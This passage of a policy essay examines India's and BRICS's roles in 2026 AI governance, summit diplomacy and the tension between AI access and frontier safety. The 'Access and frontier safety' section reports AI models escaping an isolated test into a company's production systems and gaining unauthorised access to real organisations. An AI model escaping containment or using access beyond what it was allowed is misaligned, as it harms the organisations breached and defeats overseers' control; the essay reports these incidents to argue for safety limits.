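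The new organisation also complicates Xavier's forecast, because China showed that a large group of states can still create an institution by treaty. But founding an organisation is easier than agreeing on rules, and the United States is not a member of this one. India has continued to work with China in groups where it is an equal member. In July, the members of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, signed an agreement in Bengaluru to cooperate on standards. *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, presents the agreement as the group's first joint attempt to set international AI standards.

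So governments now use small groups to secure supplies and large ones to agree on principles. Neither has produced enforceable limits on frontier AI in any of these events, which leaves the rule-making power Akbaruddin wrote about mostly with national governments and AI companies.

### Does hosting a summit give lasting influence?

Nachiappan described the New Delhi summit as a way for India to turn its domestic priorities into an international agenda and build partnerships around it. He thought the summit had strengthened India's claim to bring the Global South together. India also used the summit to sign an AI partnership statement with the United States and to launch a project with Italy and Kenya on the spread of AI in Africa.

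Other countries can easily take over India's agenda. China promises the members of its new organisation practical cooperation and training for the Global South, which is much the same as India's offer. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil attended the New Delhi summit during a state visit in February, and his government signed China's treaty five months later. Brazil did not thereby reject India's initiatives, since countries can take part in both, but its decision shows that hosting the summit did not give India an exclusive claim to lead developing countries on AI.

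India had a second chance as host when BRICS leaders met in New Delhi on 12–13 September. Their declaration recognises that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). The leaders also called for cooperation to make AI accessible, safe, secure, inclusive and reliable. In May, their foreign ministers had already called for cooperation on access to AI resources, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

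President Xi Jinping made a more concrete offer, proposing a BRICS community for open-source AI, with joint work on language models and training programmes (Raj, 2026, *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*). He also invited the members to join the Shanghai organisation. The joint declaration did not explicitly endorse his plans, according to a summary of a Japan Times report in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*.

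In *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, published by El Ciudadano (2026), BRICS leaders say they are committed to consensus. India could therefore have blocked an endorsement of the Shanghai body, and it had a motive because it is not a member. The wording alone doesn't show whether India did so. Any advantage was temporary, because China chairs BRICS in 2027 and will probably raise the subject again.

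Critics have also questioned how much goodwill the February summit earned. Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, argued that the summit's contradictions could weaken India's standing as an alternative to the American and Chinese models. Global Partners Digital, an advocacy group, complained in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) of the host's "visible cosiness" with technology companies, and its staff left unsure where progress on safe and accountable AI could happen next. Xavier notes that India calls for an open internet abroad but is among the countries that most often shut it down at home.

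Nachiappan advised the government to attach a timetable to the summit's declaration so that people would not remember the event mainly for its signals. Akbaruddin's proposal for yearly pledges on a public scoreboard would have served the same purpose by giving India a reason to follow up with every delegation after the summit. None of the seven initiatives in the 2026 New Delhi Declaration is such a scoreboard.

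### Access and frontier safety

In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the journalist Mithun MK (2026) accused the BRICS leaders of discussing how to adopt AI while AI developers were warning that development had become reckless. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

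MK wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary agreement. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, and any model that crossed an agreed level of capability would be tested further or halted. Measuring capability avoids the main weakness of Waslekar's computing cap, though governments would first have to agree on the tests. MK would combine these limits with wider access to computing, because a pause alone would preserve the American and Chinese lead.

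Kirti Vardhan Singh had given the opposing view in Geneva, saying that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take a meaningful part in AI governance. Jiang Qingquan, a Chinese researcher on BRICS, went further in China Daily, arguing that the world should work out how all countries can get and use AI before it discusses regulation. Singh's point is serious because a ministry without engineers cannot judge a safety test and will have to trust the people who wrote it.

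This is a good reason to train evaluators quickly, which costs far less than building a frontier model. It doesn't justify delaying work on frontier safety, because an AI system that breaks out of a test can harm countries that have no AI companies. India's leaders have acknowledged the danger in speeches but have not yet proposed limits. Modi compared AI to nuclear power at the February summit and warned that it would lead to destruction if it became "directionless", and Singh called for human oversight.

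With open models, access conflicts with safety. Nitin Pai and his co-authors want them because they are cheap to adopt and reduce dependence on American suppliers. Arun opposes them because users can remove the safeguards. Both are right about the effects, so a government that wants open models has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to release openly.

At the General Assembly in September, German Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul asked countries to agree on common safety requirements for the most capable models. Such requirements are compatible with the freedom to build that Jaishankar defended, as long as states accept the same tests for their own models as for everyone else's. In his reported remarks, Jaishankar did not say whether India would.

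Akbaruddin is not known to have commented on this dispute. His July 2025 proposals fall on both sides of it, since they include a fund for access and a code for frontier developers. The code would partly address MK's criticism, but it covers only disclosure, outside testing and accident reports, and would not require anyone to halt.
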